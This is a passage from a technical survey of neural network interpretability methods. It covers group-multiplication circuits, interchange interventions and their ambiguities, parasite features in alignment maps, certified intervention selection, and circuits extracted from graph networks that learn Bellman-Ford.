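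*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same design and found a different algorithm, in which neurons test where individual objects go. Suppose a neuron tests whether $xy$ moves the object in place 5 to place 1. If $y$ moves that object to place $j$, and $x$ moves whatever is in place $k$ to place 1, then $xy$ passes the test only if $j = k$. In the paper's example, $y$ contributes $2j - 6$ to the neuron and $x$ contributes $6 - 2k$, so the total is $2(j-k)$, which is zero exactly when $j = k$.

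Because of ReLU, this neuron outputs zero for the half of the mismatches that give a negative total. A second neuron with the opposite signs is active for those, and the two outputs add up to $2|j-k|$. Activity in either neuron is therefore evidence that the object does not go from place 5 to place 1. The reshuffles that do make this move form a coset, and 25 such tests, one for each combination of starting place and destination, are enough to identify any reshuffle.

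In the networks that Stander and colleagues trained, over 99% of neurons grouped their inputs by coset to some degree. Their account also predicts that replacing ReLU with an absolute value would help, because each neuron would then detect every mismatch. The representation account gives no reason to expect this improvement. When Stander and colleagues made the change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

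They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of tracking whether a reshuffle is odd or even. They also showed that counting the cosets that $xy$ and $z$ share produces logits that correlate with the trace formula, so a match between the logits and that formula is consistent with both accounts.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. Their explanation adds a set of vectors that each of the representation's matrices rearranges without taking any vector outside the set. For five objects, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each matrix rearranges them the same way the corresponding reshuffle rearranges the objects.

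The network has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors $(b, b')$. Together, they give the answer $z$ a logit of

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b' \;\text{ReLU}\big[v^\top (b - b')\big]$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector. The network never multiplies $\rho(x)$ by $\rho(y)$. The inputs and the answer affect the logit only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the reshuffle that moves nothing exactly when $z = xy$. The correct answer therefore has the same lead for every input. A Pizza circle lacks this symmetry, because its logits also depend on $a-b$.

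The formula also explains why networks learn one of the representations for five objects much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a difference that had puzzled researchers. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### Checking an account with a proof

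Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They built an idealized network from the proposed explanation and calculated the correct answer's lead over every wrong one. They then calculated how far the real network's logits could be from the idealized ones. If the lead exceeds this error for an input, the real network must get that input right. Because of the symmetry, one run of the idealized network gives the lead for all 14,400 inputs.

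They applied this to 100 trained networks. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it took about a third of the time needed to test every input. For most of the others, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks visibly broke the pattern, for example because $v$ differed between neurons. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network.

The successful proofs are strong evidence for the revised account because they start from the real weights and bound everything the explanation leaves out. The failed proofs are weaker evidence against the coset account because Stander and colleagues had not specified every weight. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about the rest, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

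All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier groups had reported, including the networks that the revised account doesn't explain. Finding representations and cosets in the neurons is therefore not enough to identify how a network combines permutations.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All of these arguments start with a description of an algorithm. Sun and Toneva instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without describing it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition requires limits on the alignment map, since an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

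Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They alter parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, to make a variant that should have the same interpretation. They then check whether the original network's activations are closer to the variant's or to the other network's. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can convert each into the other with little error.

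They repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn. The resulting score, which they call congruity, is 0 if a network's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

They first tried this on their 600 networks for detecting rearrangements, whose procedures they knew. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high, pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect how different two procedures are, as well as whether they differ.

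Sun and Toneva also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. But two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

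They prove upper and lower bounds that relate the similarity of two networks' activations to the equivalence of their interpretations. The bounds assume that the networks give similar outputs, that small changes to a circuit change the activations only slightly, and that the activations preserve the differences that matter. The bounds are loose when one interpretation has very different implementations, because activation similarity is then a poor guide to whether two interpretations are the same.

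With this method, the researcher still has to decide what counts as the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva say that the level of comparison depends entirely on which alterations the researcher uses to make the variants. If the variants of Model B keep any multiplication it does, the method tests whether Model A works the same way. If they can also replace a Clock circle with a Pizza circle, the researcher has already decided that the difference between the two doesn't matter.

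Requiring a linear map in both directions also affects the answer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that networks with a disc and networks with a torus belong to one family, because a linear map turns the torus into the disc. No linear map turns the disc back into the torus, so Sun and Toneva's measure would count the two shapes as different.

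## Interventions, and how many algorithms can pass them

If a network runs an algorithm, changing one of the algorithm's variables inside the network should change the answer the same way it would in the algorithm. Interchange interventions test this directly. Unlike a probe, they should fail on a variable that the network stores but never uses. In practice, several algorithms can pass the same interventions, and more can pass when researchers have more freedom to choose which activations represent each variable.

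### Swapping one variable

XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to build it from simpler logic gates is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, then combine the two checks with AND. Another is to check whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, then combine these checks with OR.

| A, B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
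|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Call these the AND version and the OR version. Suppose a network computes XOR perfectly, and a researcher suspects that one of its neurons holds either "at least one" or "only A". An interchange intervention needs two inputs, called the base and the source. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the steps are:

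1. Patch the neuron's activation from the source run into the base run, and record the network's answer.
2. Make the same swap in the candidate algorithm: give the variable its value from the source, and leave the other variable at its value from the base.
3. Compare the two answers.

In the AND version, "at least one" is 1 for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the answer stays 0. In the OR version, "only A" goes from 0 to 1, so the answer becomes 1. If the researcher has swapped the right neuron, the network's answer rules out one of the two versions.

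Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues define it over every pair of a base $b$ and a source $s$ from the $n$ possible inputs:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{network's answer after the swap} = \text{algorithm's answer after the swap}\,\big]$$

XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 possible swaps for each variable. The AND version and the OR version give different outputs on six of them. If the network runs the OR version and the neuron holds "only A", the AND version still gets an IIA of 10/16, or 62.5%.

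This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some alignment map pairs the algorithm's variables with parts of the network so that matching interventions always have matching effects. Researchers can check every swap only in very small networks, so they try a sample in larger ones.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats scores like IIA as averages over a chosen distribution of inputs and interventions, so changing the distribution changes what the score measures. In the XOR example, the wrong algorithm scores 75% if B is always 1 in the base inputs and 50% if B is always 0. When an algorithm has many variables, swapping each with 10% probability is a much milder test than swapping each with 50% probability.

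Small samples also add noise. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, a researcher needs about 18,400 random swaps to estimate an IIA to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance, instead of stopping when the score looks good.

### Enumerating the algorithms that pass

Several algorithms can have an IIA of 1 on the same network. Suppose a network computes XOR with a single neuron that holds A + B, and answers 1 if the sum is 1. Swapping in this neuron's value from a source input always produces the source's answer, because the output depends only on this neuron. Another algorithm could compute A − B and answer 1 if the difference is not 0. Swapping that variable also always produces the source's answer, so this algorithm has an IIA of 1 too, even though the neuron computes A + B.

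A probe would reveal this mistake, because the neuron holds the same value for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while A − B is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Swapping everything the answer depends on is a weak test for the same reason that moving a whole state between two runs on the same graph was weak evidence about looped transformers.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to compute logic gates. The networks were small enough for them to try every group of neurons as the location of each variable in a candidate algorithm. In their main example, an XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, they tested two algorithms. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and the search found 159 perfect ways to assign their variables to neurons, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

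They also searched in the opposite order, first finding circuits that compute XOR by themselves and then looking for logic gates that fit each neuron's activations. The same network had 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The numbers rose quickly with size. Among networks where the searches found anything, these were the medians:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Perfect assignments (IIA of 1) | Interpretations of circuits |
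|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 38 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Networks that computed several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues expected this, since a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons in which an unused algorithm could fit.

These counts make the problem look worse than it is, because many of the explanations barely differ. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that compute XOR and found that four of them passed. Two of the four were:

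- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

The second formula is logically equivalent to the first with its variables negated, and both used the same neurons. An interchange intervention copies a neuron's activation without regard to its label, so it cannot distinguish a variable from its negation. The other two formulas were also negated copies of each other. They compute XOR, then combine it with a redundant check that at least one input is 1. None of the four uses "only A" or "only B". For this network, the test rejected 52 formulas and left what is arguably one algorithm, with or without a redundant step.

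The location was still ambiguous, because "A OR B" matched either of two neurons. XOR is also an unusually easy test for a wrong algorithm to pass, because there are only 16 chances per variable for it to fail.

It is unclear how much of this applies to larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but they did not show that these circuits implement different algorithms. One remedy they suggest is to require an explanation to account for all of a network's states, leaving out a part only if it is shown to have no effect. An explanation that placed "A OR B" in one neuron would then have to describe what the other neuron with the same information does.

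### Maps that do the computing

In these small networks, each variable had its own group of neurons. Larger networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other variables. Researchers therefore apply an invertible alignment map $\phi$ to a layer's activations, and swap some of the coordinates that come out:

1. Compute $\phi(h_b)$ and $\phi(h_s)$ from the activations on the base and the source.
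2. Replace the chosen coordinates of $\phi(h_b)$ with those of $\phi(h_s)$.
3. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activations, and let the network continue from there.

Distributed alignment search finds the map $\phi$ by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting $\phi$ until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. This procedure favours any map that produces matching answers, even if the map, rather than the network, does the computation.

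An unrestricted map can always do this work, which is why it can match any network to any algorithm. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the order it computes them.
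- The network solves the task.

The XOR example shows roughly why this is enough. Suppose the network runs the OR version, and we want to match it to the AND version. Each input has its own activations, so $\phi$ can compute the gates in place of the network, by identifying the input and looking up the values of "at least one" and "not both". When a swap changes one of these values, $\phi^{-1}$ only has to map the new combination to some activations from which the network gives the answer that the AND version predicts. By assumption, such activations exist.

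The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. In one task, a three-layer network received four short vectors and had to decide whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With linear maps, algorithms that compute one or both equalities as intermediate values fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which could suggest that the network computes the equalities early and then combines them. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer.

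Nonlinear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. A third algorithm, which only copies the first vector before computing the answer, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small to match it. So the maps researchers can train in practice don't yet match every algorithm to every network.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about John and Mary, which the model has to complete with the right name. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size before any training, although the two smallest models can't do the task even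 after full training. A model with random weights can't be running an algorithm for a task it fails, so the perfect IIA wrongly indicated that the untrained models implemented the algorithm.

IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should have worked for new names too. The ordinary test, which used new sentences but familiar names, did not reveal this failure.

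### Restricting the map to linear functions

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can rotate and stretch the activations but can't act as a general lookup table, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Many researchers also believe that networks represent most variables linearly, as directions in activation space. If they are right, allowing only linear maps would miss few variables.

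Some of Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. The largest Pythia model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, whereas the linear map's IIA rose with the model's accuracy. The researchers say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally. Even the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task itself.

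They recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly. There is growing evidence that networks represent some variables nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those. Researchers who use probes face the same choice between linear and nonlinear maps.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can produce false matches as well. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that only separates the inputs into groups and another that only steers the output. Together they can be mistaken for a variable that the network computes from the input and then uses.

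Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. They then consider an obviously false algorithm, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

Let two numbers describe the model's state. The gender neuron is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The other number controls the verb, which is singular below 0 and plural above 0. Both subjects are singular, so their states might be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). The alignment map turns the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate mixes gender and verb number equally. Copying this coordinate from "the woman" to "the man" adds 1 to both numbers:

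$$(-1,\ -0.5) \;\rightarrow\; (0,\ 0.5)$$

The verb is now plural, so the subject's gender appears to control it, even though the gender neuron isn't connected to anything. Swapping between two masculine subjects changes nothing, as expected if the variable were real.

For any linear map, swapping one coordinate has the effect

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, w$$

The map reads the difference between source and base along the direction $r$ and writes it along the direction $w$. If the map is a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must be the same direction. Other linear maps only need $r \cdot w = 1$, so they can read along a direction that separates the inputs and write as strongly as necessary along another that changes the output.

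Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the network has both directions and the groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. Rotations can produce parasites too, but under stricter conditions, because they can't amplify the difference they read.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each rotated all the activations and then applied a linear map to two coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with strong effects in many layers. In Qwen2-1.5B, a swap at the best layer multiplied the odds of the false algorithm's predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by roughly 12, so using only rotations may not prevent a false algorithm from passing the test.

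This parasite is harmless because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. Two-digit addition is a more worrying case. The candidate algorithm is the one taught in school, which adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if their sum is at least 10, and adds the tens digits. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should turn 91 into 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such sums. Rotations didn't reveal a carry variable in it, but the more flexible maps did, and swapping that variable then changed the answer as it would in the school algorithm.

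Sutter and colleagues made three further checks, all of which suggest that this carry variable is a parasite:

- **Trying false algorithms.** They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by some other number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. No sensible account of addition has a carry that adds 7, so the success with 10 is little evidence that the model has a carry variable there.
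- **Mapping the plane.** They moved activations to many points on the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For real agreement between a subject and its verb, the singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
- **Removing the plane.** Deleting the plane from the model's activations lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%.

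The deletion result is persuasive because the drop is so small. If the digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, so deleting the only record of the carry should cause many errors. But language models sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model never used the plane. These checks also don't rule out a carry variable, since the model might represent one nonlinearly or elsewhere.

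Researchers had already argued about a narrower version of the problem. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2024) warned of "interpretability illusions", which combine a direction that has no effect on the output with a normally inactive steering direction. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction without effect is not always a mistake, because a network's real representation of a variable may point partly along directions that later layers ignore. They also argued, according to Méloux and colleagues, that such an explanation remains useful if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

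The reply about usefulness applies to parasites too, since swapping the false carry controls the answer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model adds. The reply about ignored directions is less convincing here. A parasite's two directions can both be active and have effects, and the objection to joining them is that they are unrelated in the network's computation.

### Choosing swaps on which the candidates disagree

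Even with a trustworthy map, many interventions are wasted because the candidate algorithms predict the same result. Choosing interventions for which their predictions differ is more efficient, such as lowering a settled node's distance estimate to distinguish Dijkstra's algorithm from Bellman-Ford.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a general procedure. Every intervention has a cost, which measures how far it departs from what the researchers observed, and they set a maximum cost $R$. The procedure then runs as follows:

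1. Keep all the candidates that fit the observations so far.
2. Find an intervention with a cost of at most $R$ on which two of the remaining candidates disagree, by default the cheapest.
3. Carry it out on the real network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

If the true mechanism was among the initial candidates, the procedure never discards it. When the procedure stops, every remaining candidate therefore agrees with the network on every allowed intervention within the limit, including those that nobody carried out. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this a certificate. Anyone can check that the procedure was right to stop by examining only the remaining candidates, without knowing the true mechanism.

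The certificate allows more than one algorithm to remain. For example, if the candidates are the algorithms that compute A + B and A − B, and the only allowed tests swap their single variable, the procedure would stop immediately and keep both. This is correct because none of those tests can distinguish them.

If each intervention gives a yes-or-no answer, separating $C$ distinguishable candidates takes at least $\log_2 C$ interventions in the worst case. For 56 formulas, that means at least six. Finding the separating intervention that takes the least effort can be computationally very hard, but it becomes manageable if each intervention changes only a few variables.

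Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on images of three handwritten digits. A digit counts as large if it is at least 5. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left of the other two digits if it is small and the right one if it is large. The network must classify the selected digit as large or small. In the images the researchers could observe, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could solve the task by using either shape or colour.

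When the colour and shape of the digits in an image both give the right answer, accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't show which one a network uses. Standard image networks trained on 60,000 images of this kind made no errors on new ones. But on 26% of edits to a single digit, their answers differed from those of an algorithm that uses shape, because the networks had learned to use colour.

Across 15 networks whose mechanism the candidates could express, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits to certify how a network responds to edits of one image. The edits mainly recoloured digits. Their average total cost was 4.0, compared with 5.3 when choosing at random among edits on which the candidates disagree and 33.9 when choosing at random among all edits. Most of the saving therefore comes from never making an edit on which the candidates agree, and only a little from picking the lowest-cost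 edit.

The true mechanism was among the candidates for 96% of the images. In all 1,728 runs on those images, the certificate was correct to within 0.05 of the network's output probability on every allowed intervention. Because these networks were built so that one known unit holds the information the network extracts about each digit, the researchers didn't have to search for an alignment map. In an ordinary network they would first have to find one, and a certificate would be only as reliable as that map.

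The guarantee also fails if the true mechanism is missing from the list of candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three more networks in which the pointer digit reached the output by a separate route. In every candidate, a certain unit carried the pointer, but changing that unit in these networks did nothing. When only the image was edited, the certificates were still correct, because some candidates predicted the right responses even though their mechanism was wrong.

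The procedure issued a false certificate in 97% of runs when the allowed interventions, up to a maximum cost of 1, included setting the unit directly. It did not test what the unit does because all the candidates agreed on that. Testing only disagreements is efficient because it never checks the assumptions that all the candidates share.

Random interventions can check those assumptions. Running twenty after the procedure had stopped exposed 69% of the false certificates. In 97% of runs, choosing interventions at random from the beginning showed that no candidate was right, but this took much more work. The number of random checks required depends on how often the remaining candidates are wrong. If they mispredict 5% of the allowed interventions, about 60 random checks give a 95% chance of finding an error.

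## Reading the algorithm from the weights

A network's weights determine what it computes on every input. Someone who could read them would not need to guess which activations represent which variables, but there are usually far too many weights to read. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a small graph neural network on shortest paths, and even that had 18,240 connections between neurons. They therefore looked for a circuit, a subset of connections that reproduces the network's behaviour, and read the algorithm from it.

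### Extracting and testing a circuit

The obvious way to measure a connection's importance is to remove it and see how much the output changes, but this takes a separate run for every connection. He and colleagues used a cheaper estimate called attribution patching. They ran the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy, in which every edge had weight 0 and the source had swapped its starting value with the other nodes. For a connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the score is

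$$\Big|\,\text{average of } (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}\,\Big|$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are neuron $i$'s activations in the two runs, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. The average covers all the nodes of many graphs, because a graph neural network uses the same neurons at every node.

To build the circuit, He and colleagues start with the highest-scoring connection, find the path from input to output through it with the highest total score, and add that whole path. They then repeat this for the next-highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit. Adding whole paths ensures that the circuit has no dead ends.

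A circuit is sufficient if it works when everything else is removed, and necessary if the network fails without it. In the shortest-path network, a circuit of just 10 connections passed both tests. The training graphs had at most six nodes, while the 300 test graphs had up to 200. The test loss adds up the relative errors in a graph's distances and averages the totals over all graphs. It was 0.0578 for the whole network, 0.0545 for the circuit alone and about 21,871 for the network without the circuit. (The last figure is probably so large because the loss divides by the network's answer, which may be close to 0 after the removal.)

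Passing these tests shows that the connections matter, but it doesn't show which algorithm they carry out. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the network already did well on large graphs, and He and colleagues extracted a sufficient circuit with 73 connections. After 2,000 passes the circuit had 31 connections, and by 3,000 it had the final 10. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the training loss, had pushed the other weights towards zero. The early circuits worked about as well as the final one, but a person can read 10 weights much more easily than 73.

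### Bellman-Ford in ten weights

He and colleagues trained this network to output the distance estimates that Bellman-Ford produces after two rounds. Each of the network's two layers performs one round of message passing, in which each node takes the minimum over the messages from its neighbours and itself. The small networks that compute the messages and the nodes' new vectors have two layers each.

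The circuit uses five connections per layer. Two of them add the neighbour's estimate to the edge weight, each multiplied by some factor. One passes the sum on to the minimum, and two carry the minimum to the output. All the factors are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the same neighbour still gives the minimum. For the distances to be exactly right, the factors must combine to give

$$h_v^{(1)} = a\,\min_u\big(d_u + w_{uv}\big), \qquad h_v^{(2)} = \min_u\Big(\frac{h_u^{(1)}}{a} + w_{uv}\Big)$$

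where $d_u$ is the starting estimate and $a$ can be any positive number. These are two rounds of Bellman-Ford, except that the network stores its estimates multiplied by $a$ between the rounds.

In the five-edge graph that separated Bellman-Ford from Dijkstra, the first round gives nodes a and b the estimates 1 and 4. A network with $a = 2$ would store these as 2 and 8. In the second round, node c would get the smaller of 8/2 + 1 and 2/2 + 6, which is 5. Dijkstra's estimate for c at that step is 7.

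In four more training runs from different random starts, He and colleagues found circuits that implemented the same algorithm with different neurons.

The circuit also depends on the design. In an earlier version of the experiment, the minimum covered only a node's neighbours, so the network had to compare the best neighbour's offer with the node's own estimate in some other way. It learned to use

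$$\min(x, y) = x - \text{ReLU}(x - y)$$

If the neighbour offers 7 and the node already has 4, this gives 7 − 3 = 4. If the neighbour offers 3, ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 3. This circuit had 17 connections, so someone searching only for the 10-connection pattern would have missed it.

### Reachability without a search

He and colleagues then trained one network both to output the distances and to predict whether each node was reachable from the source within two steps. Breadth-first search can determine this reachability without using edge weights. For the reachability task, they gave the network a separate input, a flag marking the source. The trained network classified every node in the test set correctly.

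Its circuit had 11 connections and was almost identical to the one for Bellman-Ford. The network did no separate search. It took the neuron that holds the distance, $z$, and computed the logit for "reachable" as

$$-0.2927\,z + 2.6463$$

The logit is positive when $z$ is below 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04. If $z$ is 3, for example, the logit is 1.77 and the node counts as reachable. Nodes that the network can't reach keep a starting value of 1,000, which stands in for infinity, so their logits are strongly negative.

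The shortcut works as long as all real distances are small. It should fail on a graph with long edges, because a reachable node with $z = 20$ gets a logit of −3.2. This is an inference from the formula, and He and colleagues did not report testing it. An easy test would be to multiply all edge weights by 50 in a graph that the network classifies correctly, while keeping the distances below the value that stands for infinity. Breadth-first search would give the same answers, but the network should now classify reachable nodes as unreachable. The exact distance at which this happens is unknown, because $z$ may be a multiple of the distance.

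The test set didn't reveal the shortcut, although its graphs were much larger than the training graphs. More graphs of the same kind wouldn't have revealed it either, because that depends on the length of the edges. The circuit alone classified 98.31% of nodes correctly, compared with 100% for the whole network, so connections outside the circuit affect a few answers. The test with longer edges should therefore use the whole network.

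The L1 penalty may have led the network to learn the shortcut instead of the textbook algorithm. The penalty favours the computation that fits the training data with the smallest total weight. A separate search would need a chain of extra weights through both layers, while the shortcut needs only one more connection and a constant.

### What shared circuits don't prove

He and colleagues also trained one network on seven tasks from the CLRS benchmark, including Dijkstra, Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm. Prim's algorithm connects all the nodes with the smallest total edge weight by repeatedly adding the lightest edge between the nodes connected so far and a new node. Each task had its own input and output layers, and all seven shared a central network with 99,712 connections.

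For each task, they extracted a circuit from the central network, starting from the 500 connections with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the total size of the weights in both, divided by the total size of the weights in either. The circuits for Dijkstra, Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm overlapped substantially. So did those for depth-first search and two tasks whose standard solutions rely on it.

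In this benchmark, the Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford tasks have the same inputs (a source and edge weights) and the same required output (each node's predecessor on its shortest path). The overlap could therefore come from the network using a single method for both tasks, rather than two algorithms that share some computation. The overlap doesn't show which method that would be, although Bellman-Ford suits this kind of network better.

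Prim's algorithm takes the same inputs as Dijkstra's but produces a different output, so the overlap between these two is more interesting. It could come from a shared procedure for choosing the next node, which is nearly the same in both algorithms, or from the connections that take in edge weights. The overlap measure also gives large network weights more influence, so a few strong connections could account for much of the overlap.

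Accuracy is another problem. On graphs with 80 nodes, the network got 81.5% of the answers right for Dijkstra, 82.6% for Bellman-Ford and 48.2% for Prim's algorithm. A circuit that faithfully reproduces a network's behaviour also reproduces its mistakes, so these circuits can't be exact versions of the textbook algorithms.

### When low loss implies Bellman-Ford

The shortest-path network had ten connections, the number a theorem had predicted. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that a network of this design must implement Bellman-Ford if it reaches a low enough loss on certain small graphs.

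They start with a network that has one layer and five parameters:

$$h_v = \text{ReLU}\Big(w_2 \min_u \text{ReLU}\big(W_{11}x_u + W_{12}w_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

Here $x_u$ is the neighbour's current estimate. When neither ReLU has a negative input, the neighbour's estimate is multiplied by $w_2W_{11}$, the edge weight is multiplied by $w_2W_{12}$, and the constant term is $w_2b_1 + b_2$. One round of Bellman-Ford requires both factors to be 1 and the constant to be 0.

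Eight training graphs are enough to force this. Four have a single edge, each with a different weight. The correct answer equals the edge weight, so the network can fit all four only if the factor for the edge weight is 1 and the constant is 0. The other four have two edges and fix the factor for the neighbour's estimate in the same way. This network needs no penalty because its five parameters can't fit the data in any other way.

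Larger networks have many other ways to fit a few small graphs, so the main theorem needs more assumptions:

- The network has $L$ layers that take a minimum over neighbours, and it learns $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford, where $K$ is at most $L$. Each of its small networks has $m$ layers of weights.
- Edge weights are never negative. The source starts at 0 and every other node at a number larger than the sum of all the edge weights.
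- The training set contains a particular collection of graphs, with $M$ reachable nodes in total.
- The loss is the average absolute error plus $\eta$ times the number of non-zero parameters, where $\eta$ is less than $1/\big(2M(mL + mK + K)\big)$.
- The trained network's loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible value, and $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\eta$.

Under these assumptions, the network's distances are nearly correct on every graph, however large. Nerem and colleagues state a maximum relative error of $M\epsilon$, but their proof gives $2M\epsilon$. For the two-layer network that learns two rounds, even $2M\epsilon$ is always below 10%.

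The proof has four steps:

1. **Bellman-Ford is cheap.** Suitable weights implement $K$ rounds exactly with $mL + mK + K$ non-zero parameters. When $m$, $L$ and $K$ are all 2, this is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.
2. **Nothing cheaper works.** Any network with fewer non-zero parameters gets some training graph badly wrong. The resulting error costs more than the entire penalty for Bellman-Ford, so leaving out a necessary weight never pays. An unnecessary weight costs $\eta$, which is more than $\epsilon$ allows. A network with a low enough loss therefore has exactly this number of non-zero parameters.
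3. **Few formulas remain.** With so few parameters, the network reduces to $K$ rounds of $h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_u \big(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k w_{uv}\big)$, in which only the factors $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ are still open.
4. **The data fix the factors.** If two training paths differ in the weight of one edge, the correct answers differ by the same amount. The factors must therefore combine to give that edge a total factor close to 1.

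Step 2 relies mostly on two training graphs. One is a single edge of weight 1, whose ends have distances 0 and 1. If any layer's update ignored its input, the network would give both ends the same answer, so every layer must have some non-zero weights on its input.

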